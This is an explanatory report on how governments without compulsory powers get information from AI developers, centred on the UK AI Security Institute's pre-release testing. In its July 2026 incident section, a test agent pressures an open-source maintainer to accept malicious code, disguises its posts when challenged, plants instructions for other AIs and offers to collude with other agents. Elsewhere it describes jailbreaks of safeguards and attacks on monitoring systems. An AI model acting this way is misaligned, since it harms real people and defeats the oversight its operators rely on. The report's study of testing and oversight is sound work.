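# How governments without subpoena power get technical information from AI developers

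## What agencies without compulsory powers ask for, and why companies answer

Governments that want to know what an advanced AI model can do depend mostly on the company that built it. The developer has the model before anyone else, runs the first tests on it, and knows how hard its own staff have tried to break it. Officials in many countries follow frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Most of these officials have no legal power to make a developer tell them anything, so they ask. They negotiate pre-deployment access, which is permission to test a model before its release. They also attend confidential briefings, send questionnaires, and write conditions into contracts. Some rely on an independent go-between that sees confidential material and shares its findings but not the material itself.

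Agencies without compulsory powers ask for capability information, which is evidence of what a model can do, how reliably, and with which safeguards on or off. Safeguards are the training, filters and monitoring meant to stop a model from helping with harmful tasks. The definition includes them because a model that refuses to write attack software may or may not be able to write it, and a determined user can sometimes get round a refusal.

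### Compulsory powers, and who lacks them

Compulsory powers are legal authority to order disclosure and punish refusal. One form is the subpoena, a formal demand for documents or testimony. In a report to Congress, the US Justice Department counted any power that lets a federal agency make such a demand as an administrative subpoena, whatever the power is called. The Congressional Research Service's *Administrative Subpoenas in Criminal Investigations* (2012) puts the number of grants of this power at over 300. The statute behind each grant ordinarily sets its scope and how it is enforced. If a company refuses to comply, the agency usually has to go to court, where the standard for enforcement is low. In a dispute over tax summonses, the Supreme Court required a legitimate purpose, relevance to that purpose, information the agency did not already hold, and correct procedure. A company that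 defies the court's order risks punishment for contempt.

A public body needs statutory authority to issue a subpoena, and those with the most technical skill in frontier AI tend not to have it. Test institutes, such as Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), examine models that developers agree to show them. Standards agencies write guidance. A technology ministry can invite a chief executive to a meeting but usually cannot demand a test log. For foreign governments, the developer's staff, servers and records are also in another country, and international forums have no jurisdiction. The European Commission is a partial exception, since its enforcement powers over general-purpose models began in August 2026.

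A body without compulsory powers may also belong to a department that has them, as CAISI belongs to the US Commerce Department. In June 2026, after the US government and AISI had spent weeks helping to test the safeguards on Anthropic's model Fable 5, Anthropic received a letter with a binding order to cut off every foreign national from Fable 5 and its sister model Mythos 5. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the letter gave no details of the security concern, and it shut both models down for all customers to comply. The government did not publish the letter, but a US official confirmed to Bloomberg, in *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026), that it came from Commerce. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) identifies the most likely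 basis as a 2018 export-control law, under which Commerce can privately inform a company that it needs a licence. Commerce lifted the order on June 30, once Anthropic had agreed to steps against misuse of Fable 5's hacking abilities, according to Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (2026).

That was a power to stop a product, not to demand information. But it can still help an agency get information, because a company that wants a halt lifted has good reason to explain itself.

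### The US reporting duty of 2023 to 2025

The United States did try compulsion when President Joe Biden issued Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023, directing the Commerce Department to require developers of the most powerful models to report to it. He relied on the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets the president obtain information about the industrial base "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise". Companies had to report their training plans, who held the model weights (the numerical parameters that make up a trained model), how they protected both, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers attack a system to find its flaws.

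The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security sent out a mandatory survey on January 26, 2024. That September, in the Federal Register (2024), it proposed repeating the survey every quarter. A company would notify the bureau if it was conducting a training run of more than 10²⁶ computational operations, if it planned to do so within six months, or if it was acquiring a computing cluster above a set size. The bureau would then send questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer, 14 days to complete a deficient filing and seven days to clarify any remaining points. The bureau expected between zero and 15 companies to cross the thresholds. It promised confidentiality under the same Act.

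According to the Commerce Department's *Commerce Marks One-Year Anniversary of Historic Biden-Harris Administration Executive Order on AI* (2024), companies had by then reported red-team results, training plans and large computing clusters under the duty. The announcement contains no findings from those tests, and the only next step it gives for the reports is the proposal to collect them quarterly. The duty, as proposed, also didn't let officials use the models themselves, so they had to rely on the companies' written answers.

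Opponents disputed the order's legal basis. At a U.S. House of Representatives hearing, one member objected that Congress had never authorised such regulation and asked what handing over proprietary test results had to do with defence production. The Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research centre, argued that the order stretched the Act beyond its purpose. President Donald Trump rescinded the order on January 20, 2025, before any court had settled the question and while the quarterly rule was still a proposal. The rescission did not change the Act. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes federal policy since then as largely voluntary. The pre-release reviews in Trump's Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 are also voluntary.

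### What there is to ask for

The requests an agency can make range roughly from those that require the least commitment from a company to those that expose it the most.

1. **Published documents.** The main one is the system card, which a developer publishes with a model to report its tests and safeguards. The agency learns what everybody else learns.
2. **Spoken briefings.** Staff can take questions and say things they would not write down. The agency goes home with notes and nothing to test.
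3. **Internal test results.** These run from a bare yes or no, through methods and sample sizes, to full reports with transcripts.
4. **Use of the model.** The agency runs its own evaluations, structured tests of a model's abilities, behaviour or safeguards, and no longer has to take the developer's word for the score.
5. **Use with safeguards reduced.** The developer supplies a version without the training that makes it refuse, or switches off the filters around it. The tester can then estimate what the model could do for someone who got past them.
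6. **Training and internal-deployment records.** These cover what went into the model and what the company's own staff do with it.

The fourth and fifth rungs cover many degrees of access, which *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sets out. With "black-box" access, a tester sends prompts and reads the replies, with the model's safeguards on or off. "Grey-box" access adds a partial view of the internals, such as the probabilities the model assigns to each possible next word, or permission to train the model further on the tester's own data. "White-box" access opens the internal states in full. The length of access matters as much as its depth. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, yet AISI had less than a week with Anthropic's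 Claude Sonnet 4.5. Testers with one to three weeks can often find only the obvious weaknesses, because they have no time to build new tests or repeat failed ones. The ladder is therefore only a rough ranking, since an agency could easily learn more from a full internal report with transcripts than from four hurried days with the model.

The top rung matters more as developers put their best models to work on their own research before anyone outside has seen them. Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, sort what an outsider should ask into four categories. *Capabilities* covers how far internal models outstrip public ones and what share of the company's computing they take up. *Usage* covers the tasks they do and whether they run unsteered for minutes or for days. Under *safety mitigations* come the monitoring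 of these models and any attempts to make a model fool its monitors, and under *governance* the forbidden uses, the staff with access and the reviews of both. A company unwilling to answer everything should, they suggest, start with four questions that cost it little:

- Which worrying behaviours does it watch for, and what will it do on seeing one?
- How do its internal models differ in ability from its public ones?
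- What safety measures cover them?
- What proportion of changes to its training pipeline does a human expert review, and how?

The proposal acknowledges that a reader of such a report cannot easily confirm it and that a developer could understate its risks. These weaknesses have led to interest in an even more intrusive arrangement. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) argues for having outside evaluators work in the developer's offices, with roughly an employee's access to systems, staff and logs.

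California law already requires developers to give some of this top-rung material to a public body, though not to a test institute. Under SB 53, large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months.

### Why a company would answer, and why it would not

Companies cooperate partly because they get free expert labour. Anthropic and OpenAI gave AISI and CAISI unreleased versions of their classifiers, the filters that screen what goes into and comes out of a model. The government testers found ways past them, including "universal jailbreaks" that work across many kinds of forbidden request, and the companies used the findings to strengthen their safeguards. Governments also know things that a company cannot lawfully find out for itself. A developer without cleared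 staff can hardly judge whether its model's answer about a nuclear device is accurate enough to be dangerous. Similarly, the benchmark that decides whether a model counts as a "covered frontier model" under Executive Order 14409 is classified, so a developer has to talk to the government to find out whether its model is covered.

Money is another reason to cooperate. Three days after that order, Trump directed the national security agencies to work with industry to get the most advanced models to their staff, and a developer whose models officials already know presumably has an advantage in selling to them. Cooperating also helps companies that want to look more careful than their rivals. Developers who fear legislation have a further reason, because cooperating now weakens the case for it. Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026) reports that when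 Trump signed the voluntary order, Senator Josh Hawley welcomed it and added "I would go farther", pointing to his own bill that would make reporting mandatory.

Companies also have concrete reasons to refuse. Access gives away trade secrets, sometimes in unexpected ways. A tester may be able to work out a model's size and architecture from its next-word probabilities alone. Evaluators who visit several companies may unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. Information can also leak from the government. The Congressional Research Service warns that a federal store of model details and vulnerabilities would itself attract attackers, and the law firm Jenner & Block, in *New AI Executive Order*, tells developers to insist on legal and technical protection against onward sharing before they hand over a model. Papers held by the government may also be requested under freedom-of-information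 law. US law exempts trade secrets and confidential commercial information, but officials and judges, not the company, decide what qualifies.

Liability may be the hardest of these to remove by negotiation. A written finding of a flaw is evidence that the company knew of it, and promises of confidentiality do not bind a court. A federal judge made the bank Capital One hand over its security consultant's report on a data breach. Charnock and colleagues point out in the paper on embedded assessments that a voluntary system puts this risk only on the companies that take part. Testing also takes staff time and can delay a release. And after June 2026, a developer has to consider that one office may test its model amicably while another prepares an order against it. No one has shown that Anthropic's voluntary testing caused the order, but it did not prevent it.

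### Selective disclosure, and when silence is informative

Companies have reasons both to answer and to withhold, so most will answer in part and choose what to leave out. Suppose a company has tested how much its model helps an attacker, on a scale from 0 (no help) to 100. Before hearing from the company, the agency thinks every score is equally likely. The company can disclose the score or withhold it, but cannot forge it, and it wants the agency to believe the score is low.

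If the agency keeps assuming a score of 50 when the company discloses nothing, the company will disclose any score under 50 and withhold the rest. This selective disclosure gives the agency an overall picture that is too favorable, even though every document it receives is genuine.

A warier agency reasons that a silent company must have a score between 50 and 100, where 100 is the worst, so 75 on average. But a company with a 60 would rather disclose it than be taken for a 75. The agency therefore infers that a company that stays silent scores above 75, or 87.5 on average. The same step repeats until only a company with the worst score has nothing to gain by disclosing, and the agency can infer that score from silence. Economists call this unravelling.

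The argument needs the agency to know that the company has a result to hide. Let *p* be the probability, in the agency's eyes, that the company ran the test at all, and *t* its estimate of the score when it hears nothing, on a scale from 0 to 1. A company that ran the test hides any score above *t*. Silence then comes from two sources: untested models, with weight 1 − *p* and average ½, and hidden scores, with weight *p*(1 − *t*) and average (1 + *t*)/2. Setting *t* equal to the average over both gives

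*pt*² − 2*t* + 1 = 0, so *t* = (1 − √(1 − *p*)) / *p*.

If there is a 50% chance that the test took place (*p* = 0.5), the cut-off *t* is about 0.59, so companies hide every score above 59. An agency that hears nothing guesses 59, but the hidden scores average 79. The cut-off rises to 76 at *p* = 0.9. If the test certainly took place, the cut-off is 100 and companies can't hide any score.

Companies can have legitimate reasons for not answering an agency, but the agency cannot tell whether a silent company is protecting its architecture or hiding a bad test score. One of the easiest questions for a company to answer is whether it has run a given test. A truthful yes reveals no trade secrets, so the company cannot cite them as a reason not to answer.

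Real developers run many tests, which gives them more choice about which results to report. In the paper on access, Charnock and colleagues note cases where developers report results only with safeguards applied, which makes a system look less dangerous than it would be if somebody broke those safeguards. An agency cannot count on outside testers to supply the missing results. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) grades the written safety policies of 12 developers. Scores for openness about test results range from 0% to 77%, and none of the 12 commits to letting external evaluators report without suppression. The example also leaves out lying. In the paper on internal deployments, Charnock and colleagues think the incentive to mislead is weak, because published commitments leave a record that regulators can later hold against a company. That is plausible for outright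 false statements but much less so for omissions.

### Five tests of usefulness

An agency can receive a great deal and learn little. Five tests help to tell the difference.

Information is *specific* if it identifies a particular ability, fault or number. For example, METR, a non-profit evaluator, found that changing a single setting in Anthropic's systems caused them to misclassify the traffic of internal AI agents, making it much less likely that anyone would monitor it. An engineer can investigate that fault. A general statement such as "We monitor our internal models" is not specific, even if it is true.

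Information is *checkable* if someone other than the developer can confirm it. Full transcripts of a test meet this standard, and so does a model that the agency can query for itself. OpenAI once attested to METR that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. The assurance was useful, but METR could not confirm it from the attestation alone.

*Timely* information arrives while it can still affect a decision. Anthropic announced a large jump in its Mythos model's hacking ability before releasing the model, which gave defenders some warning. A system card published on release day is late for an agency worried about what a model does inside the company, because the internal use has already happened.

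Information is *new to the agency* if officials could not have read it elsewhere. A score from a model version without safeguards qualifies if the developer left it out of the system card. A private briefing that only goes through the system card gives officials nothing new.

Finally, information is *acted on* if somebody does something different because of it, such as a developer repairing a filter or a ministry warning hospitals. The jailbreaks that government testers found in Anthropic's and OpenAI's classifiers meet this criterion. On the public evidence, the reports Commerce collected under Executive Order 14110 do not, since no decision is known to have depended on them.

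The public evidence is incomplete. Commerce kept those reports confidential, and the early testing agreements that Anthropic and OpenAI signed with CAISI's parent agency did not provide for public transparency about the tests, according to the Congressional Research Service. If a tester finds a flaw and the developer quietly fixes it before release, outsiders may never learn of it. Newspapers report refusals, disputes and the successes that companies want to advertise, so the public record overrepresents these cases. A test with no public record should be counted as unknown rather than failed.

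## The UK AI Security Institute's access to unreleased models

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) was the first government institute set up to test frontier models, but it can examine an unreleased model only if the developer agrees.

The arrangement dates from May 2023, when Prime Minister Rishi Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in Downing Street. Each agreed to let British officials test new models before release, according to TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025). In June, Sunak announced that the companies would give "early or priority access to models for research and safety purposes". He launched AISI in November at a summit of world leaders at Bletchley Park, and it took over the work of a small task force.

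The government and the companies interpreted the agreed wording differently. The government asked for the model weights. The companies refused to hand over their most valuable property, partly because other governments, democratic or not, could then ask for the same. Officials soon realised that they could run the tests they wanted through a chat interface, so they dropped the request and privately conceded that it had been a mistake. According to TIME, officials thought it far more important to stay on good terms with the companies than to press them and risk losing access.

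Testing through a chat interface raised another problem. The models stayed on the companies' computers, and a company that could watch the tests might adjust its model to hide unsafe behaviour. As a compromise, the companies would not log AISI's tests or make individual testers identify themselves.

### How coverage grew

AISI had begun testing unreleased models by February 2024. That May, the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* (2024) cited press reports that three of the four major developers had failed to give AISI the access it requested to their latest models. Wired-Gov reported that a House of Commons committee had raised the same concern. According to Computer Weekly, the committee asked the government to confirm which models AISI had tested before release, what it had found, and whether the developers had changed anything as a result.

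The public could not learn this from AISI's first published results, which also came out in May 2024. The results covered five models that were already publicly available, according to AISI's *Fourth progress report*. AISI gave the models colour names such as "red" and "purple" and did not name their developers, as Tech.eu's *AI Safety Institute releases LLM safety results* (2024) noted.

AISI had evaluated 16 models by November 2024, according to *Our First Year*, by its director, Ilott, and its chief technology officer, Leung. TIME established that AISI had tested at least three frontier models before their launch: Google's Gemini Ultra, OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. By December 2025 the total was more than 30, according to *Our 2025 year in review*, by AISI's next director, Beaumont (2025). Neither total separates unreleased models from those already on the market, which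 AISI can test without a special agreement.

In the government's most recent statement, in August 2026, AI minister Kanishka Narayan told Sandle of Reuters, without giving a number, that AISI had pre-deployment access to almost every frontier model from Western companies. A month earlier he had told Parliament, more narrowly, that AISI receives the recent "core" models of Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026). Both statements allow for exceptions. Leading Chinese developers are outside the arrangement, but many of them publish their weights, so AISI can test those models after release.

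AISI also became a more useful partner as it grew. It had just over 30 technical staff in May 2024 and now lists more than 100, along with £66 million a year in funding and priority use of Britain's public supercomputers. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), reprinted from the New York Times, puts the 2026 budget of AISI's American counterpart, CAISI, at about $10 million. Most AISI staff earn up to £145,000, and many of them turned down far more from AI companies. Written agreements have followed. Anthropic, OpenAI and the Canadian developer Cohere committed to working with AISI as part of broader memoranda with the UK government, Google DeepMind signed a research agreement in December 2025, and Microsoft became a partner in May 2026.

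### A pre-deployment test, step by step

AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from October 2024, describes how a test is meant to run. Before AISI receives the model, its staff write and review the experiments, choose which human or machine scores to compare the results with, and draft the report with the results left blank. They start early because the model may arrive only days before its release. Each company and each exercise gets a code name, and only people on a named list may see the details.

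AISI normally tests a model by sending prompts to the developer's servers. It asks for both the version the public will get and a "helpful-only" version, which lacks the training that makes a model refuse. It also wants to switch the surrounding filters on and off, and to train the model further on its own examples. With the safeguards on, testers can measure how much work it takes to get past them. AISI also asks for regular talks with the developer's engineers and for the company's internal test results, so that it can calibrate its own.

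This is what AISI says it needs, but developers do not always supply all of it. Anthropic and OpenAI have gone further in some respects, giving AISI non-public tools and details of how their safeguards operate for work on those safeguards, according to AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*.

The time allowed decides how deep the testing can go. AISI planned three tiers:

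- **Light:** automated tests that take a few days, or one to two weeks with checking and reporting.
- **Standard:** one to two weeks of work by hand, including new attack strategies and some probing by experts. A worrying result in the light tier triggers it.
- **Elevated:** several weeks of expert testing. This can include "uplift" studies, which measure whether people do better at a task with the model than with existing tools such as a search engine.

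AISI had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is only enough time for the light tier. AISI has considered doing most of the work on an earlier "proxy" version of a model, but nobody has settled how similar a proxy must be for its results to apply to the final version.

The tests combine several methods. In automated tests, the model answers hundreds of questions, and a second model grades the answers against a rubric that specialists wrote. In others, the model acts as an agent, with software tools and a goal such as breaking into a practice computer. Human experts also question the model at length, which gives more detail but covers less, since they usually try each scenario only once.

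AISI then reports its findings to the developer, ideally before release, as it did after testing o1 jointly with its US counterpart. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* (2024) records that the two institutes shared their findings with OpenAI before the release on December 5, 2024, and published a summary 13 days later. AISI tested o1 on 47 hacking challenges, 32 of them private. On those at the level of a cybersecurity apprentice, o1 solved 36%, while the best comparison model solved 46%. The US institute used 40 public challenges, of which o1 solved 45% and the best comparison model 35%. An official who saw only one of these results could easily have misjudged how o1 compared with its rivals. The copy of o1 that OpenAI supplied also had trouble using software tools. The testers adjusted their own software to help it, and warned that a better-tuned version might score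 higher.

AISI left its biology results for o1 out of the published summary. Ilott and Leung explain that AISI's results often contain sensitive material, and TIME reports that AISI cites intellectual property as well as security. AISI's description of its method does not mention any right for developers to veto publication, but a developer still has some leverage over AISI because it can decline to supply its next model. AISI cannot veto a release, and Ilott and Leung stress that it never endorses a model as safe.

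### The Mythos results

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but withheld it from general release because it feared the model could find and exploit flaws in computer networks around the world. According to The Star, AISI was the only government body outside the United States to receive the model for safety testing. AISI published its findings six days after the announcement.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* covers two kinds of test. One is "capture-the-flag" challenges, in which a model has to exploit a weakness in a target system to retrieve hidden text. Mythos succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025. That figure is an average of five runs, each limited to 50 million tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes).

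These challenges test one skill at a time, whereas a real attack links many steps together. AISI therefore built "The Last Ones", a simulated company network that an attacker can take over in 32 steps. AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours to do this. Mythos was the first model to complete the whole attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16. Mythos failed on a second simulated network, "Cooling Tower", which focuses on industrial control systems. It got stuck in the ordinary IT part of that network, so AISI learned little about how well it attacks industrial equipment.

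AISI concluded that Mythos can attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own once someone has given it access. The simulated networks had no human defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms, so the results do not show that it could break into a well-defended company. The results may also understate the model's ability, because its performance was still rising when it hit the limit of 100 million tokens per attempt, and an attacker with more money could let it continue.

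The April results for Mythos Preview were out of date within weeks, and an agency relying on them would have underestimated the newer version that AISI tested in May. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that the newer version completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten. The rise from three to six completions of The Last Ones is weak evidence of improvement, because two models that each succeed 45% of the time would differ by three or more successes in ten attempts about a quarter of the time. The Cooling Tower result is more convincing, because no model had completed it before.

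### What AISI found across developers, and what companies fixed

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, combines two years of test results, which show a government how capabilities are changing better than a single test could. In early 2024, models completed just over 10% of apprentice-level hacking tasks, and by late 2025 the best averaged 50%. The length of the hacking tasks that models could complete, measured by the time a human expert would need, doubled roughly every eight months. By May 2026, AISI was reporting that the doubling had sped up.

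AISI wrote more than 280 open-ended biology questions, on which people with doctorates or similar experience scored 38%. Models passed that mark in 2024 and have since exceeded it by up to 60%. AISI also ran a study in which people without scientific training wrote laboratory protocols for recovering a virus. Those using a frontier model had 4.7 times higher odds of producing a feasible protocol than those using only the internet. This result is more relevant to a security ministry than an exam score, though writing a protocol is easier than carrying it out.

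On 11 simplified tasks related to self-replication, in which a model would copy itself to other computers, the best success rate rose from under 5% in early 2023 to over 60% in summer 2025. AISI had seen no model try to self-replicate unprompted. It cautions that its scores probably understate what models can do. When its engineers spent two weeks improving the software around one leading model, that model's score on a set of hacking tasks rose by nearly ten percentage points.

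AISI also found a universal jailbreak for every system whose safeguards it tested. It compared how two systems released six months apart handled requests about biological misuse. An expert broke the earlier one in ten minutes with a publicly known method, while the later one took more than seven hours and required a new method. Two systems are too few to establish a trend, and biological misuse is among the most heavily defended areas. AISI found much less progress elsewhere, and almost no link between a model's capability and its resistance to attack. Resistance depended mostly on how much effort a company had put into its defences.

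Officials could use this information to ask a company about its spending on safeguards. But the report does not compare named developers, so the public cannot tell whose safeguards failed in ten minutes.

In September 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI described weaknesses that government testers had found. *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security* (Whittaker, 2025) summarises their accounts. OpenAI gave AISI helpful-only versions of its models and let it read the written reasoning of the automated monitor that checks for misuse. AISI reported more than a dozen vulnerabilities in the safeguards of GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, a version that carries out tasks online. OpenAI responded by changing its products, how it enforces its usage policies and how it trains its filters. Anthropic had AISI and CAISI attack successive versions of the filters on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1.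 Anthropic then changed the filters' design, improved specific filters, and revised how it monitors for and responds to incidents.

AISI still finds ways past safeguards after repairs like these. In spring 2026 its team broke through the safeguards on OpenAI's newest ChatGPT in about six hours and got hacking tips out of it, according to The Star. Xander Davies, who leads the team, said that companies try to fix what it finds and "report something back to us", though AISI also depends on the companies for those reports.

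### The tests of July 2026

AISI's most serious accident resulted from its deep access. On July 28, 2026, its security staff noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. An AI agent was sending the data during a routine hacking test. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes what the staff then found.

AISI had been comparing two cyber ranges, using seven models and 122 runs. In ten of those runs, agents took 19 actions on the live internet that went beyond the test. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two, both in a single run. In the worst case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the volunteers who maintained the project and invented several identities to pressure one of them to approve the code. When someone challenged it in public,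 it edited its earlier posts to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code. Agents also sent harmful files to real people, planted instructions where other AI systems might pick them up, and left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same task.

Some press accounts combine this case with others. Axios covered AISI's disclosure together with another tester's in *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), and reported that the models "sometimes succeeded" in compromising outside systems. According to AISI, the most serious attempts failed, a few actions had limited effects, and its investigation found no real-world harm. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, so they did not break out of a sealed environment. It had also switched off the developers' filters against hacking. It did both to measure the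 most that the models could do.

AISI accepts much of the blame. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task within the rules. Nobody had told the agents to leave real people alone, and no system monitored the test as it ran. AISI had judged open internet access acceptable for weaker models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough. But agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had what they needed to complete the task within the rules. According to AISI's technical report, quoted in Willison (2026), it is uncertain how far the agents understood that their targets were real.

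AISI responded quickly compared with other such disclosures. It stopped the runs within an hour of the alert and published its account a week later, after notifying the code-hosting site GitHub. It planned an outside review by the non-profit evaluator METR, and Anthropic said it would also examine the transcripts. According to AISI's *Updates on AISI's work*, by the end of September it had built a simulation of this kind of attack and found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra engaged in it more often than earlier OpenAI models. AISI can also run the simulation on future models.

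### How much 122 runs can show

Nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs (21%) contained an unsanctioned action, compared with one of GPT-5.6 Sol's 35 (3%) and none of the other five models' 44 combined. These results show that Mythos 5 can behave this way, but they are a poor guide to how often it would. The runs were not independent, because later agents found and used accounts that an earlier one had left behind, and most of the 19 actions came from one agent's long effort.

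Rare behaviour raises the opposite problem, since a test can easily miss it. If a model misbehaves in 1% of runs and the runs are independent, the chance that all 122 runs are clean is 0.99¹²², or about 0.29. The testers then have about a 71% chance of seeing the behaviour at least once. In general, if a behaviour occurs in a share *r* of runs, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* runs is 1 − (1 − *r*)ⁿ.

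| Number of runs | Chance of seeing a behaviour that occurs in 1% of runs | Chance if it occurs in 0.1% of runs |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 1% |
| 35 | 30% | 3% |
| 122 | 71% | 11% |
| 299 | 95% | 26% |

Mythos Preview had ten attempts at The Last Ones. Ten attempts are enough to show that a model can complete an attack, but they would probably miss a habit that appears once in a hundred runs. Even 122 runs would most likely miss a behaviour that occurs in 0.1% of runs, which would turn up about a thousand times in a million uses. A short testing window therefore matters even when a developer supplies everything else, because testers can do fewer runs and a clean result is weaker evidence that a behaviour is absent.

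### What AISI does not get to see

AISI's researchers do not receive information about how the leading models are trained, according to The Star. AISI says its collaborations give it privileged access to companies' "development approaches". Both statements can be true if engineers explain their methods without handing over the training data or records. The Ada Lovelace Institute points out that testers who don't know what data a model learned from cannot easily guess which unexpected abilities to look for.

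AISI has begun to see a little of what companies do internally. In July 2026 it described attacking the systems frontier companies use to monitor their own AI agents, to find out what those systems would miss. Companies choose whether to invite this work, and it doesn't give AISI a right to inspect their internal rules, logs or incident files.

The Ada Lovelace Institute also warns of a "bait and switch", in which AISI tests one version of a model and the company builds its products on another. This can happen unintentionally, because small changes after the test can alter how a model behaves, as the two Mythos Preview results suggest. It is also uncertain when AISI will get to test new models, now that the US government has asked to test them first.

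### Whether access should be a legal duty

British governments have been promising and postponing a law since 2024. In November of that year, Ilott and Leung wrote that the government planned to put AISI on a statutory footing, which would give it more power and independence. The legislation was also meant to make it easier for AISI to work with more companies (Hersey, 2024, *UK AI Safety Institute tests 16 models in first year*). Within days, the science minister, Patrick Vallance, told lawmakers that testing might stay voluntary even so (Hersey, 2024, *Voluntary approach to AI safety testing could stay, UK science minister says*). By August 2026, the government had not announced any requirement for developers to submit models.

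Narayan defends the voluntary system on the grounds that it works. He told Reuters that only Britain and the United States have this kind of access, and that he cares more about protecting the public than about "the mechanism". He would consider regulation if the present system stopped being enough. Britain also has less flattering reasons for caution, according to TIME. It has little jurisdiction over companies based mostly in America, and it wants their investment.

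In 2024, after interviewing dozens of people who work on AI evaluation or on safety in other industries, the Ada Lovelace Institute compared AISI to a medicines regulator that tests drugs by the manufacturer's standards and can't keep any of them off the market. It called for powers to demand models, training data and documents, and to block releases that look too dangerous. Companies would have to comply as a condition of doing business in the UK, a market of nearly 70 million people. An effective system could cost more than £100 million a year, which a levy on the industry might cover.

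Without such a law, Parliament has little recourse. In an August 2025 open letter, 60 lawmakers accused Google DeepMind of breaking a public safety pledge by releasing its Gemini 2.5 Pro model without key safety information (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust*).

If the minister's "almost every" is right, the critics' evidence of refused access is out of date. Their point about dependence still holds, because companies that cooperate today may stop when a test becomes inconvenient. A legal right to a model would matter most then. It would do less to secure the help that made AISI's safeguard work productive, such as engineers explaining how a filter works, because people compelled to answer tend to say only what they must. A law could set a minimum and leave the rest to agreement, but its drafters would have to define what must be tested. As eWeek notes,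 a bare model and an agent with tools, passwords and internet access pose different risks. The July incident does not settle the argument, because AISI already had full use of both models but lacked control over its own test.

The government could publish a list of the models that AISI has tested before release, as the Commons committee asked in 2024, without passing a law. At present a developer can decline a request from AISI without the public finding out, so people can't learn anything from the refusal.

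### The five tests

AISI's information is usually specific. The Mythos results identify a model, a task and a number of attempts, and the companies learned of each flaw individually. The public Trends Report gives specific information about abilities but does not identify developers.

The main advantage of testing over briefings is that the government can check the information itself, because AISI's staff run the model and keep the transcripts. Outsiders have to trust AISI, because many of the tasks are private and some of the models are restricted.

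Whether test results are timely depends on who needs them. OpenAI had the o1 findings before release, but the public waited 13 days for them. Defenders got the first Mythos results while the model was still closed to the general public. Even a pre-release test may come late for risks from a developer's internal use of a model.

Much of the information is new to the agency, especially the results from tests with safeguards off. The private biology results are probably new to it too, though nobody outside can judge them.

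Companies have clearly acted on AISI's findings, and the repairs at OpenAI and Anthropic are among the best-documented effects of any voluntary arrangement with a government. These were repairs to products and filters, not decisions to delay or cancel a release. AISI has also briefed national security officials and run exercises with them, but the public record does not link any particular test result to a minister's decision.

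## The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation's testing agreements

AISI's American counterpart, CAISI, also tests models before release, and it too needs the developer's consent. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement laboratory. CAISI may know more than AISI about the leading developers' models, since most of those developers are American, but it has published far less about them. In June 2026 the White House told it to stop publishing its model assessments.

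### From two agreements to five

The office began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute. It signed its first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Giants Open Frontier AI Models to Federal National Security Tests*. It planned to work with the UK AI Safety Institute to suggest safety improvements to both companies, according to Campus Technology's *NIST's U.S. AI Safety Institute Announces Research Collaboration with Anthropic and OpenAI* (2024).

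The agreements survived the change of president. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established the institute as CAISI, without "safety" in its name. According to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, people expected the office to turn to speeding up AI, but it went on testing models. In autumn 2026 CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI, and NIST now uses it as the title of its main AI web page.

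On May 5, 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, CAISI had also renegotiated the two older agreements to fit Lutnick's instructions and Trump's AI Action Plan.

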